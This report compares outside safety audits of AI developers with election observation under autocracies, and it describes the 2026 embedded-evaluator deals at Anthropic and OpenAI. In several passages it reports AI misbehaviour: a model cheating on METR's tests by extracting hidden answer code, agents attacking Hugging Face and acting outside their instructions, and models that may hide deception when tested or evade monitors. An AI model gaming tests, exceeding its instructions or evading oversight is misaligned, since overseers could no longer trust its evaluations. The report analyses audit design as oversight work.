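# External safety audits of AI developers compared with elections under electoral autocracy

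## What controlled elections and external AI audits are

An electoral autocracy is an undemocratic government that holds multiparty elections. An external audit of an AI company is an assessment of its models or safety practices by an outside organisation. In both cases, those being judged set many of the conditions. A ruler often appoints the officials who run the election, and an AI company decides which auditors to admit and which records to show them. Political scientists have studied elections of this kind for more than twenty years. Audits of this kind largely took shape in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models, began to let outside evaluators work with their internal systems.

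### Elections that are real but unfair

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced the idea of competitive authoritarianism in a 2002 article, which described undemocratic regimes in which they thought the opposition could challenge "and even oust" those in power. Their 2010 book, *Competitive Authoritarianism*, defines such a regime more fully as a civilian government with formal democratic institutions that most people regard as the main route to power, but in which incumbents (the ruler or party in office) abuse the state to gain a large advantage over their opponents. Competition is "real but unfair". Levitsky and Way counted 33 such regimes that existed in 1995, more than the number of full democracies in the developing and post-communist world.

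The unfairness separates these regimes from democracies. Levitsky and Way start from four usual requirements of democracy: free and fair elections, full adult suffrage, broad civil liberties, and no unelected authority, such as an army, that limits what elected officials can do. They add a fifth, a reasonably level playing field. Incumbents everywhere have some advantage in money and publicity, but in a democracy it does not seriously weaken the opposition's ability to compete. One reason to treat the playing field as a separate requirement is that a government can tilt it without stuffing a ballot box or closing a newspaper, for instance when allies of the ruling party own the private television stations. Another is that much of the tilting happens between elections, so people who judge only the election often miss it.

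Competition is real in these regimes, unlike in full autocracies, where the opposition has no viable legal way to contest executive power. Some full autocracies, such as China, Cuba and Saudi Arabia, have no national democratic institutions. Others hold elections, but repression, bans on candidates or massive fraud make the result certain in advance. Levitsky and Way place Egypt, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan after the Cold War in this second group, which they call hegemonic. In a competitive authoritarian regime, opposition parties open offices, recruit candidates and campaign in public, though cheating may still decide the outcome. Fraud in Serbia in 2000 and in Ukraine in 2004 came to about 10% of the vote, enough to change the result but too little to make voting pointless.

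The term electoral autocracy covers both competitive and hegemonic autocracies. It comes from V-Dem, a democracy research project that classifies countries as closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies or liberal democracies. Our World in Data (2026) republishes this classification. According to Re: Russia, an analysis site that summarised V-Dem's 2026 figures, 57 countries are electoral autocracies, with 3.8 billion people, nearly half of the world's population, and another 35 are closed autocracies. Scholars draw the boundaries between these categories differently, so the counts depend on the measure.

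Peru under Alberto Fujimori, president from 1990 to 2000, shows how the competitive kind works. Opposition parties seriously contested elections, but the government turned the courts and the tax agency into "a shield for friends of the regime and a weapon against its enemies", a phrase Levitsky and Way quote from another scholar. Repression of this sort can apply the law correctly in each case and still be abusive, because the authorities pursue opponents for offences they overlook in allies. Someone who watched only the polling stations in Mexico's 1994 election would have found little wrong, because the voting was technically clean. But the ruling party had so much more money and media time that one scholar compared the contest to a football match in which one side also fielded the umpire.

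### Election observers

An election observer mission is an outside team that watches an election at the government's invitation and publishes a judgment of it. One of the best-known organisers is the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. ODIHR's *Methodology* describes a typical mission as having about 12 core members, several dozen long-term observers and several hundred short-term ones. Their work covers much more than election day, for the reason Mexico illustrates. They review the election law and the performance of the officials who run the vote, then follow the campaign, access to the media, the handling of complaints, the voting, the count and the announcement of results.

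ACE Project's *Election Observation*, part of an online reference work on elections, lists the conditions that observation missions should insist on, starting with an official invitation from the electoral authority or the foreign ministry. The conditions come from the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, a code that 49 organisations have joined, according to ACE Project's *International Election Observation*. If a condition isn't met, a mission may have grounds to withdraw. Withdrawal is close to the only sanction observers have, since they cannot enter a country against the will of its government. Observer organisations also choose where to go, and they usually pass over established democracies and clearly authoritarian states in favour of countries where the quality of the election is in doubt.

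### External audits of frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define these as models no more than a year behind the best available. They want auditors to verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. A claim might be as simple as the amount of computing power used to train a model. By their definition, both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

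Few audits yet meet that description. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. An AI auditor often first has to work out what to measure, whereas an election observer can hold a government to its own election law. The term "external audit" therefore has to include exploratory testing, and evaluators often prefer the term "third-party assessment."

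Outsiders cannot judge a developer's safety work from public information alone, because some of the relevant details are kept confidential to avoid helping attackers or competitors. The developer's own assurances are weak evidence, because it is also trying to release products quickly and ahead of its rivals. An external auditor can address both problems by examining the confidential material and publishing a conclusion, as accountants do for a company's books. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason for audits, saying that the company wants to be publicly accountable for decisions whose full basis it will not publish.

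There is some evidence that outside testing improves safety. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States, which found problems that developers then fixed before release. Those cases show that audits help when the developer also wants the problem fixed, but they are weaker evidence that audits help when a finding would delay or stop a release. Developers also have commercial reasons to want audits. Brundage and colleagues list trust among business and government customers, an advantage in bidding for contracts, and evidence for use in court. A favourable report benefits a developer commercially, much as an observer mission's approval benefits an incumbent.

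Four organisations do much of the work described in the rest of the comparison. OpenAI named all four as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, 2026.

- METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a nonprofit that has tested frontier models since March 2023. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply it with model access and usage, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.
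- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave and builds tools for overseeing them.
- Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes.

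Goodfire fits the definition of an external auditor least well. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

### Levels of access

Access means what an auditor may see and use. It comes in roughly four levels, and the level affects which risks the auditor can investigate.

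The lowest level is the public interface, through which any customer can send a model requests and read its answers. Evaluators need no invitation to use it. METR sometimes tests models after release without the developer's involvement, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. But evaluators cannot use a public product to examine models that a company uses only internally, or to check how well the company monitors them.

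With more access, the auditor can also read a model's chain of thought, the raw text in which it works through a problem before answering. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that is capable of deception and aware that it is being tested could appear harmless and then behave differently in use. Reading the reasoning can reveal some such cases, but only when the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo therefore also asks for access to the model's internal workings.

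The third level adds training checkpoints and records. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4. But according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluations until recently often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. With a series of checkpoints and the training data, an evaluator can look for when a bad behaviour appeared and whether the training rewarded it. METR's first planned assessment at OpenAI is at this level. It covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and includes checkpoints,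 transcripts and monitoring records from that run.

At the fourth level, the auditor works inside the company as an embedded evaluator. The auditor can then question staff and study the procedures around a model, checking, for example, whether monitors cover every internal use and what the company does when one raises an alarm. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months within OpenAI. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Working on site does not guarantee such deep access, however. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks on site are "not comparable" to employee-level access.

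Access is also different from assurance, the confidence that an audit can justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. The first corresponds to the best practice they found at the start of 2026. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Below the third level, an auditor has to trust part of what the company provides.

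### Four controls

People who write about AI audits usually compare them with inspection in other industries. Brundage and colleagues compare them with inspection of financial accounts, food supply and consumer products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) quotes that passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and attacks it by holding METR to the independence rules for accountants. No published work appears to compare AI audits with elections under autocracy, so this report builds the comparison from two separate literatures, on authoritarian elections and AI evaluation.

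In this comparison, the developer corresponds to the incumbent and the auditor to the observer mission. The worry is that audits will be imitative institutions, meaning bodies or procedures that have the form of a check on power while the party being checked controls how they work. The comparison does not assume that they are. Oppositions sometimes win the unfair elections that Levitsky and Way describe, and a controlled audit may likewise produce a result the developer did not want. How likely that is depends on four controls.

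The first is control over who may examine the election or the developer. A government invites the observers and can leave out a critical organisation. A developer picks its auditors and may also vet them individually. For example, each member of Transluce's embedded team needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

What examiners may see also depends on their access and on the audit's scope, meaning the questions, models and period it may cover. Observers who arrive on election day miss the preceding months, when the incumbent may have gained an unfair advantage. Similarly, auditors who receive only a finished model don't see how it was trained. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

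Developers can also remove information from an auditor's report before publication, under a contractual redaction right. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and how far its findings depended on the removed information. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check the conclusions against it.

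The last control is over what must happen after a bad finding. ODIHR makes recommendations after an election and tries to keep discussing them with the government, which decides whether to act on them. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. Under Transluce's agreement, the complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the published terms don't require OpenAI to take any step in response.

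## How incumbents keep elections and control them

Unfair elections favor the incumbent largely because the incumbent controls money, television and the courts, and because of the rules on who may run and who may observe the vote.

### Money, media and law

Incumbents use the state both to enrich their own party and to deprive its rivals of money. Levitsky and Way report that Taiwan's ruling Kuomintang owned a business empire worth $4.5 billion, whose profits let it outspend its opponents by more than 50 to 1 in elections. They also report that Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, admitted to spending 13 times as much as the two main opposition parties combined in 1994. Punishing the opposition's donors can cost less than outspending it, and can deter other companies from donating. Ukraine's tax authorities routinely went after businesses that financed the opposition, and in Ghana such businesses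 lost government contracts.

Incumbents often control the media through owners and payments rather than censors. Under President Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine, the head of the presidential administration owned a popular television station and sent all the major stations orders on how to cover events. In Peru, private stations signed contracts with the state intelligence service, which paid them up to $1.5 million a month to limit their coverage of opposition parties. Independent newspapers often circulated freely in such countries, but they generally reached only a small urban elite.

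Incumbents fill courts and election commissions with allies, who then settle disputes in their favour. In Belarus in 1996, the constitutional court stopped parliament from impeaching President Alexander Lukashenko, who went on to consolidate autocratic rule. Incumbents also use the law against critics. Russia jailed the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky on tax charges after he began to finance opposition groups in 2003. Independent newspapers in Croatia had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits by 1997, and heavy fines forced several newspapers in Cameroon to close. In Malaysia and Ukraine, the threat of legal action led many journalists to censor themselves.

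### The menu of manipulation

The political scientist Andreas Schedler gives a fuller list of techniques in *The Menu of Manipulation* (2002), which treats a democratic election as a chain of seven conditions, each of which an incumbent can break. The examples in this table are Schedler's.

| What a democratic election requires | How an incumbent can prevent it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voters choose the people who hold real power | Keep top offices or whole areas of policy out of elected hands | Taiwan until the early 1990s, where voters filled only lower offices |
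| Parties and candidates can form freely | Ban, disqualify or divide the opposition | Kenya and Zambia, where nationality rules kept out serious rivals |
| Voters can learn about the alternatives | Repress critics, or deny them media and money | African countries where state violence accompanied contested elections |
| All adults can vote | Expel voters, or design registration rules that exclude them | Mauritania's persecution of black citizens who did not speak Arabic |
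| Voters can choose without outside pressure | Intimidate voters or buy their votes | Zimbabwe's violence against the opposition in 2000 |
| Every vote counts equally | Falsify results, or bias the rules that turn votes into seats | Mexico, where little more than a third of the vote could secure a majority in the legislature |
| Winners take office and govern | Overrule elected officials or remove them | Chile after Augusto Pinochet, where the military kept a guardian role |

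In Schedler's chain, one broken link makes an election undemocratic, however well the others hold. By that standard, an AI audit with excellent access would be worthless if the developer could suppress the report. But Schedler admits that no democracy meets all seven conditions perfectly. Someone has to judge how severe a violation must be to break a link, and that judgment depends on the country.

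If any broken link is enough to control an election, an incumbent who loses one technique can switch to another. Schedler compares the techniques to organ pipes, some of which must go up when others go down. Mexico roughly followed this pattern. In the early 1980s, when the ruling PRI came under pressure to democratise, it used fraud to stop the opposition from gaining ground. Reforms then made elections cleaner, and the party relied more on its advantages in state money and media coverage. After the media opened up too, local party bosses turned to intimidation and vote buying, mostly without effect. The PRI lost the presidency in 2000, which suggests that an incumbent can run out of good substitutes. Schedler does not know whether other countries follow the same sequence.

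### Choosing the candidates and the observers

Vetting candidates lets an incumbent settle much of an election before the campaign starts. In Iran, state agencies and religious authorities openly examine candidates' revolutionary credentials. Other countries use rules that look more neutral. Côte d'Ivoire, for example, began to require presidential candidates to prove that they and their parents were Ivorian, which kept the former prime minister Alassane Ouattara out of the 1995 and 2000 elections.

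The political scientist Susan Hyde argues that exclusion seldom provokes severe criticism because outsiders find it hard to prove the motive. In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011), she writes that bureaucratic failures give incumbents similar cover. When an election office loses a candidate's papers or leaves the voter register out of date, observers may be unable to tell manipulation from incompetence. AI auditors face the same difficulty when a developer gives them incomplete records.

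Incumbents can choose election observers as well as opponents. Before Zimbabwe's 2000 election, President Robert Mugabe issued a general invitation to observers, then kept changing the conditions until election day. His government refused British observers and all nongovernmental organisations. It also insisted that the European Union's team include only citizens of EU countries, which shut out planned members from Kenya and Nigeria. Missions from two African intergovernmental organisations praised the election, while the EU reported serious flaws. For the 2002 election, Mugabe excluded observers from six European countries, and the EU abandoned its mission and imposed sanctions. By one estimate, Zimbabwe lost $4 billion in development aid in the year after the election.

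Because ODIHR was already criticising its elections, Russia also promoted friendlier observer missions from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries with a reputation for praising blatantly fraudulent elections. In 2003 a Russian nongovernmental organisation appeared with the same name as the Commonwealth's monitoring arm and issued almost identical reports. Hyde suspects that the aim was to create confusion. Groups like these are low-quality monitors, which approve flawed elections without a serious method.

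A government can also admit serious observers and then attack them. Zambia's government sought and welcomed an EU mission for the 2001 election. Almost immediately, it accused the mission of favouring an opposition candidate, although the observers had not yet made any statement.

### Why rulers keep elections

Holding and controlling an election takes a lot of effort, and a dictator could refuse to hold one. Schedler (2010), in *Authoritarianism's Last Line of Defense*, observes that electoral autocracies instead accept representative institutions and manipulate them. Political scientists have several explanations for this choice, which differ on whom the ruler is trying to influence and how honest the election must be to influence them.

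Hyde argues that governments invite election observers to gain legitimacy abroad. The argument starts from George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they refuse to pay full price for a good car, and its owner needs a way to prove its quality. Governments that wanted aid, investment or diplomatic support from democracies had a similar problem. Some leaders who meant to hold honest elections invited foreign observers as proof, and other leaders saw the rewards and copied them. Eventually, foreign governments assumed that a country without observers had something to hide, unless it was already an established democracy. By 2006, international observers were attending more than 80% of the world's elections.

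A ruler who plans to cheat then faces the dilemma in Hyde's title: refusing observers looks like an admission of guilt, but inviting them risks exposure. The dilemma exists only because observation can hurt rulers who cheat. If inviting observers were no riskier for them than for honest leaders, outsiders would learn nothing from an invitation. In Hyde's data, critical reports continued as observation spread, which suggests that cheats had not learned to fool every mission.

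Another political scientist, Judith Kelley, gives more credit to activists who promoted election monitoring. Hyde replies that the invitations came first. Between the 1950s and 1990, the United Nations turned down many requests to monitor elections because it considered monitoring a violation of national sovereignty.

Foreign pressure cannot fully explain why these rulers keep elections. *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way 2020) describes how Western governments lost much of their will and ability to promote democracy in the early twenty-first century. Some rulers took advantage, such as Hun Sen of Cambodia, who had allowed competitive elections under intense pressure in the 1990s but later banned the main opposition party. Most did not follow. Of the 35 regimes in Levitsky and Way's earlier study, only five were hegemonic or closed autocracies in 2019, while fifteen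 were democracies and fifteen were still competitive authoritarian. Levitsky and Way point out that people in most countries still regard multiparty elections as the most legitimate route to power. Many rulers also keep elections partly because they lack the disciplined party and security forces they would need to abolish competition.

Elections can also give a ruler information that is otherwise hard to get, because people who fear a dictator hide their opinions and officials exaggerate their own success. Beatriz Magaloni's *Voting for Autocracy* (2006), a study of Mexico under the PRI, describes how election results helped the party identify its supporters and opponents, so that it could reward loyal districts and withhold money from disloyal ones. Huge victories also convinced ambitious politicians that leaving the party was hopeless. These two uses conflict, because a ruler who inflates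 the result to look invincible learns less from it. The need for information is therefore a reason to keep part of the process honest.

Rulers can buy off rivals through elections too. Jennifer Gandhi's *Political Institutions under Dictatorship* (2008) is mainly about parties and legislatures, which in Gandhi's account give outside groups a controlled place to bargain over policy. A ruler who needs more cooperation, or faces a stronger opposition, has to concede more. An opposition politician who holds a seat and wins some concessions has something to lose from a revolt, but a seat that brings no influence or income will not keep a serious rival quiet.

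The last explanation concerns the ruler's own allies. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik finds that about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means fell to insiders rather than to popular uprisings. The allies also have reason to fear the ruler, since no independent court can stop the ruler from taking their share of power. Regular meetings of a party, council or legislature help both sides by letting the allies see what the ruler is doing and spot a broken promise early. Svolik argues that this works only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Once the ruler is strong enough to ignore them, the meetings can continue without restraining the ruler. Svolik's argument applies less directly to popular elections than to parties and legislatures, but it explains why a ruler might accept an institution that reveals unwelcome facts.

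### Do the institutions matter?

All these explanations except weakness treat an institution as something a ruler adopts to stay in power. Carl Henrik Knutsen, also a political scientist, calls this a functionalist approach. Thomas Pepinsky doubts that the institutions do as much as the approach implies. His *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2013) draws on two critical traditions that see such institutions as by-products of deeper political, social and economic relations.

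Suppose a rich party and a divided opposition allow a ruler both to set up a compliant legislature and to govern for thirty years. A researcher comparing many such countries might wrongly conclude that compliant legislatures prolong dictatorships. Pepinsky (2014), in *Authoritarianism*, adds that the same kind of institution can have very different effects in different regimes. If the same holds for AI audits, the wording of an audit contract matters less than the bargaining power of the parties, such as whether the developer could lose important customers by refusing an audit.

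Comparing countries provides part of the reply. Pepinsky accepts that a specialist on one country can easily exaggerate how distinctive it is, and that comparison corrects for this. *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival* (2012) covers authoritarian regimes in 108 countries from 1946 to 2002, and its statistical model allows institutions and regime survival to influence each other. Regimes with legislatures were less likely to give way to another dictatorship, and regimes with parties were more likely to become democracies. If both institutions merely reflected the ruler's strength, it is hard to see why they would be associated with such different outcomes, although a statistical model can't rule out every hidden cause.

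Random assignment deals with hidden causes better. In an Indonesian election, Hyde worked with a mission that sent observers to randomly chosen villages, and their presence changed the vote there. Because the villages were chosen at random, the country's balance of power cannot explain the difference between those with observers and those without. Pepinsky may be right that a ruler's strength largely determines which institutions a country gets, but those institutions can still have effects that the ruler did not choose.

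### Six predictions for AI audits

The following predictions about AI audits are inferences from this research, and none of these political scientists made them. They do not depend on a developer's motives. If a company restricts an audit to protect trade secrets, outsiders learn as little as they would if it had something to hide.

1. Developers will admit auditors who are unlikely to hurt them, and lenient auditors will multiply. Mugabe kept out likely critics, and Russia promoted friendlier missions alongside ODIHR's. It would count against this prediction if developers kept admitting auditors that had already published damaging findings about them, or let an independent body choose the auditor. A shortage of lenient auditors in 2026 would be weaker evidence. According to Hyde, the reputations of most observer organisations were clear only by 2000, after decades of missions, and AI auditors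 have had much less time to acquire reputations for leniency.

2. Trouble will move to places that auditors do not examine. This is displacement, and the PRI's changing methods are an example. If auditors test only finished models, more problems should arise during training or in models that the company uses internally. Nobody has to plan this, since staff in a hurry may do risky work wherever it meets the least scrutiny. A fall in problems under audit, with no rise elsewhere, would be evidence against displacement. Finding trouble in an unaudited area is not enough to confirm it, because the trouble may have been there before the audit began.

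3. Auditors who need another invitation will soften their verdicts. In 2000 Zimbabwe revoked the visas of staff from two American organisations that had announced, before the vote, that the conditions for a credible election did not exist. AI auditors who want to continue their work inside a company also need its consent. The election evidence is mixed, however, since critical reports remained common as observation spread. The prediction will look wrong if auditors with continuing access are as critical as those who expect no further invitation, and if developers invite the harshest ones back.

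4. Developers will cut damaging evidence from reports and punish insiders who talk. Incumbents can silence many people by suing a few journalists or investigating a few donors. The equivalents in an AI company would be redactions and the dismissal of staff who spoke to auditors or the public. Companies also have legitimate secrets, so the test is which evidence they remove. Redactions that fell equally on flattering and damaging evidence would count against the prediction. So would a record of employees who criticised the company to auditors and suffered no harm to their careers.

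5. An audit will be only as strong as outsiders demand. Governments invited observers to obtain aid and recognition, and they could restrict competition more safely when foreign pressure weakened. In Hungary, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán packed the constitutional court and brought much of the private media under his influence after 2010, while a divided EU did little to punish him. For AI developers, the outsiders who matter most are probably governments, customers and investors. If their interest fades and auditors keep the same access, the prediction is wrong, or at least too strong. Most competitive elections, after all, survived the decline of Western pressure. An audit that a developer strengthened mainly to reassure its own staff would also count against it, and would fit Svolik's theory better.

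6. Because audits are real, they will sometimes produce a defeat that is costly to undo. Opposition parties beat incumbents in Nicaragua in 1990, Zambia in 1991 and Kenya in 2002. Robert Guei, who had led a coup in Côte d'Ivoire, got the supreme court to bar 14 of the 19 prospective presidential candidates in 2000, and still lost to one of those who remained. For a developer, a defeat would be a finding that delayed a release, forced an expensive change or became public over the company's objections. The prediction fails if many audits pass without such a finding, or if developers can bury one and drop the auditor at little cost. Audits would then resemble the elections of a hegemonic regime. Hegemonic rulers also choose friendly observers and silence critics, so a real defeat would be the clearest sign that audits are more than a display.

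## What developers control in the audits of 2026

Until 2026, outside testers mostly examined models shortly before release. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators work on site, and much of what the evaluators were allowed to do there was public. The terms differ between the two companies, and OpenAI's terms also differ from one auditor to another.

### From finished models to internal systems

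OpenAI has worked with outside testers since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. Some organisations ran their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. Others reviewed OpenAI's methods. Individual experts tried the models on problems from their own fields and scored the help they received.

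Outsiders gained some influence by reviewing a developer's methods, even without much access. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a version to have harmful abilities, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Few outside organisations could have afforded to repeat this experiment. OpenAI instead showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks, changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations, and explained why it declined others.

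In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, OpenAI listed the outsiders who had tested its o3 model. They included the British and American government institutes, as well as METR and Apollo Research, and they received early checkpoints and the candidates for launch. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR was concerned about how little time it had to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. METR added that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

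Outside reviewers also began to examine a company's reasoning about risk. The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had limited a planned outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer would have checked whether Anthropic followed its own procedures but not whether they made its models safe. METR's reviews in 2026 went beyond that limit. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. It released both its original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and explained how the two differed.

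By then METR had also tested some of Anthropic's internal systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). The attacks revealed several new vulnerabilities. METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered February and March, also went beyond released models.

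Tests of single models continued, but METR's 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how little such a test can settle. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in more of METR's tests than any other public model run on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if it discarded those attempts.

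METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour. But a future model that appeared to misbehave less often might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that an evaluator could not rule this out with a traditional test before release, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

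### The incidents and pledges of 2026

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had a series of incidents with their AI agents. On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that pre-deployment tests had missed and that came to light when staff used an internal model built for long tasks. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. Details then emerged of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reports that incidents of agents acting outside their instructions came every week or two from late August. By September 25, Cotra notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety.

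In September, Amodei called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its rivals did. In the passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei says the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and their training processes are safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on September 12 with a pledge that used the same phrase.

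Ten days later, OpenAI said that it planned to admit assessors earlier in a model's development, and it named four areas for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The first was its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. A safety case must state its assumptions and the risk that remains. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed the conditions it sets, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wanted them to test whether its safeguards could withstand attempts to bypass them.

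The federal government became involved on September 29, when President Donald Trump met technology executives at the White House. Six AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic, which signed the accord, says the companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

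Anthropic and OpenAI made nearly the same promise in September, but by November they had put quite different arrangements in place. Anthropic announced METR's embedded team on October 15, and OpenAI announced its four assessors on November 16. OpenAI said its programme was a way of meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz considers much stronger.

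### The agreements compared

The table uses the four controls over an audit to compare the three embedded arrangements whose public terms are the most detailed. METR and Goodfire also have agreements with OpenAI.

| Control | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff | Transluce staff whom OpenAI has approved |
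| What they may see | Employee-like access to internal tools and systems | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems over four months; pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety case documents over six weeks |
| What they may publish | Risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto but can redact narrowly | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using what employees tell them | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
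| What follows a finding | METR publishes its assessment | OpenAI can ask for a delay before publication | OpenAI can ask for a delay; a board committee receives the unredacted findings |

### Who may examine

Both companies chose their own auditors. Anthropic says its criteria include expertise in testing the most capable models and in how such tests go wrong. It also expects evaluators to be independent, meaning they should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic gives these other evaluators less access and more limited publication rights than it gives METR.

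Besides vetting Transluce's staff, OpenAI says it has rules for embedded assessments that cover disclosing conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". In other industries, a cooling-off period usually restricts people from moving directly between an auditor and the company it audits.

Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment for this work, but the developers cover some of the costs. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly to analyse data, for an assessment published in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. In 2025, OpenAI offered all of its outside assessors compensation, which some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.

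### What examiners may see

Anthropic has gone furthest towards treating evaluators like staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the METR team its own equipment and workspace. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the six METR employees can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. An evaluator with such standing access can follow up a surprising result without negotiating for each new source of evidence.

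METR had worked inside Anthropic before the company announced the team. To assess how much AI is speeding up research there, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on site from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

OpenAI grants access according to the question an assessor is studying. The material can include source code, training data, model checkpoints, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, but each assessor receives only part of it. Apollo's scope, for example, consists of four claims:

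- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Evidence could refute any of these claims, which partly answers Cotra's complaint that AI companies rarely make safety claims this clear. Apollo will assess them in two stages. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo selected released and unreleased models, relevant training data and evaluation results, and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged. OpenAI will also provide access to researchers who can explain the context.

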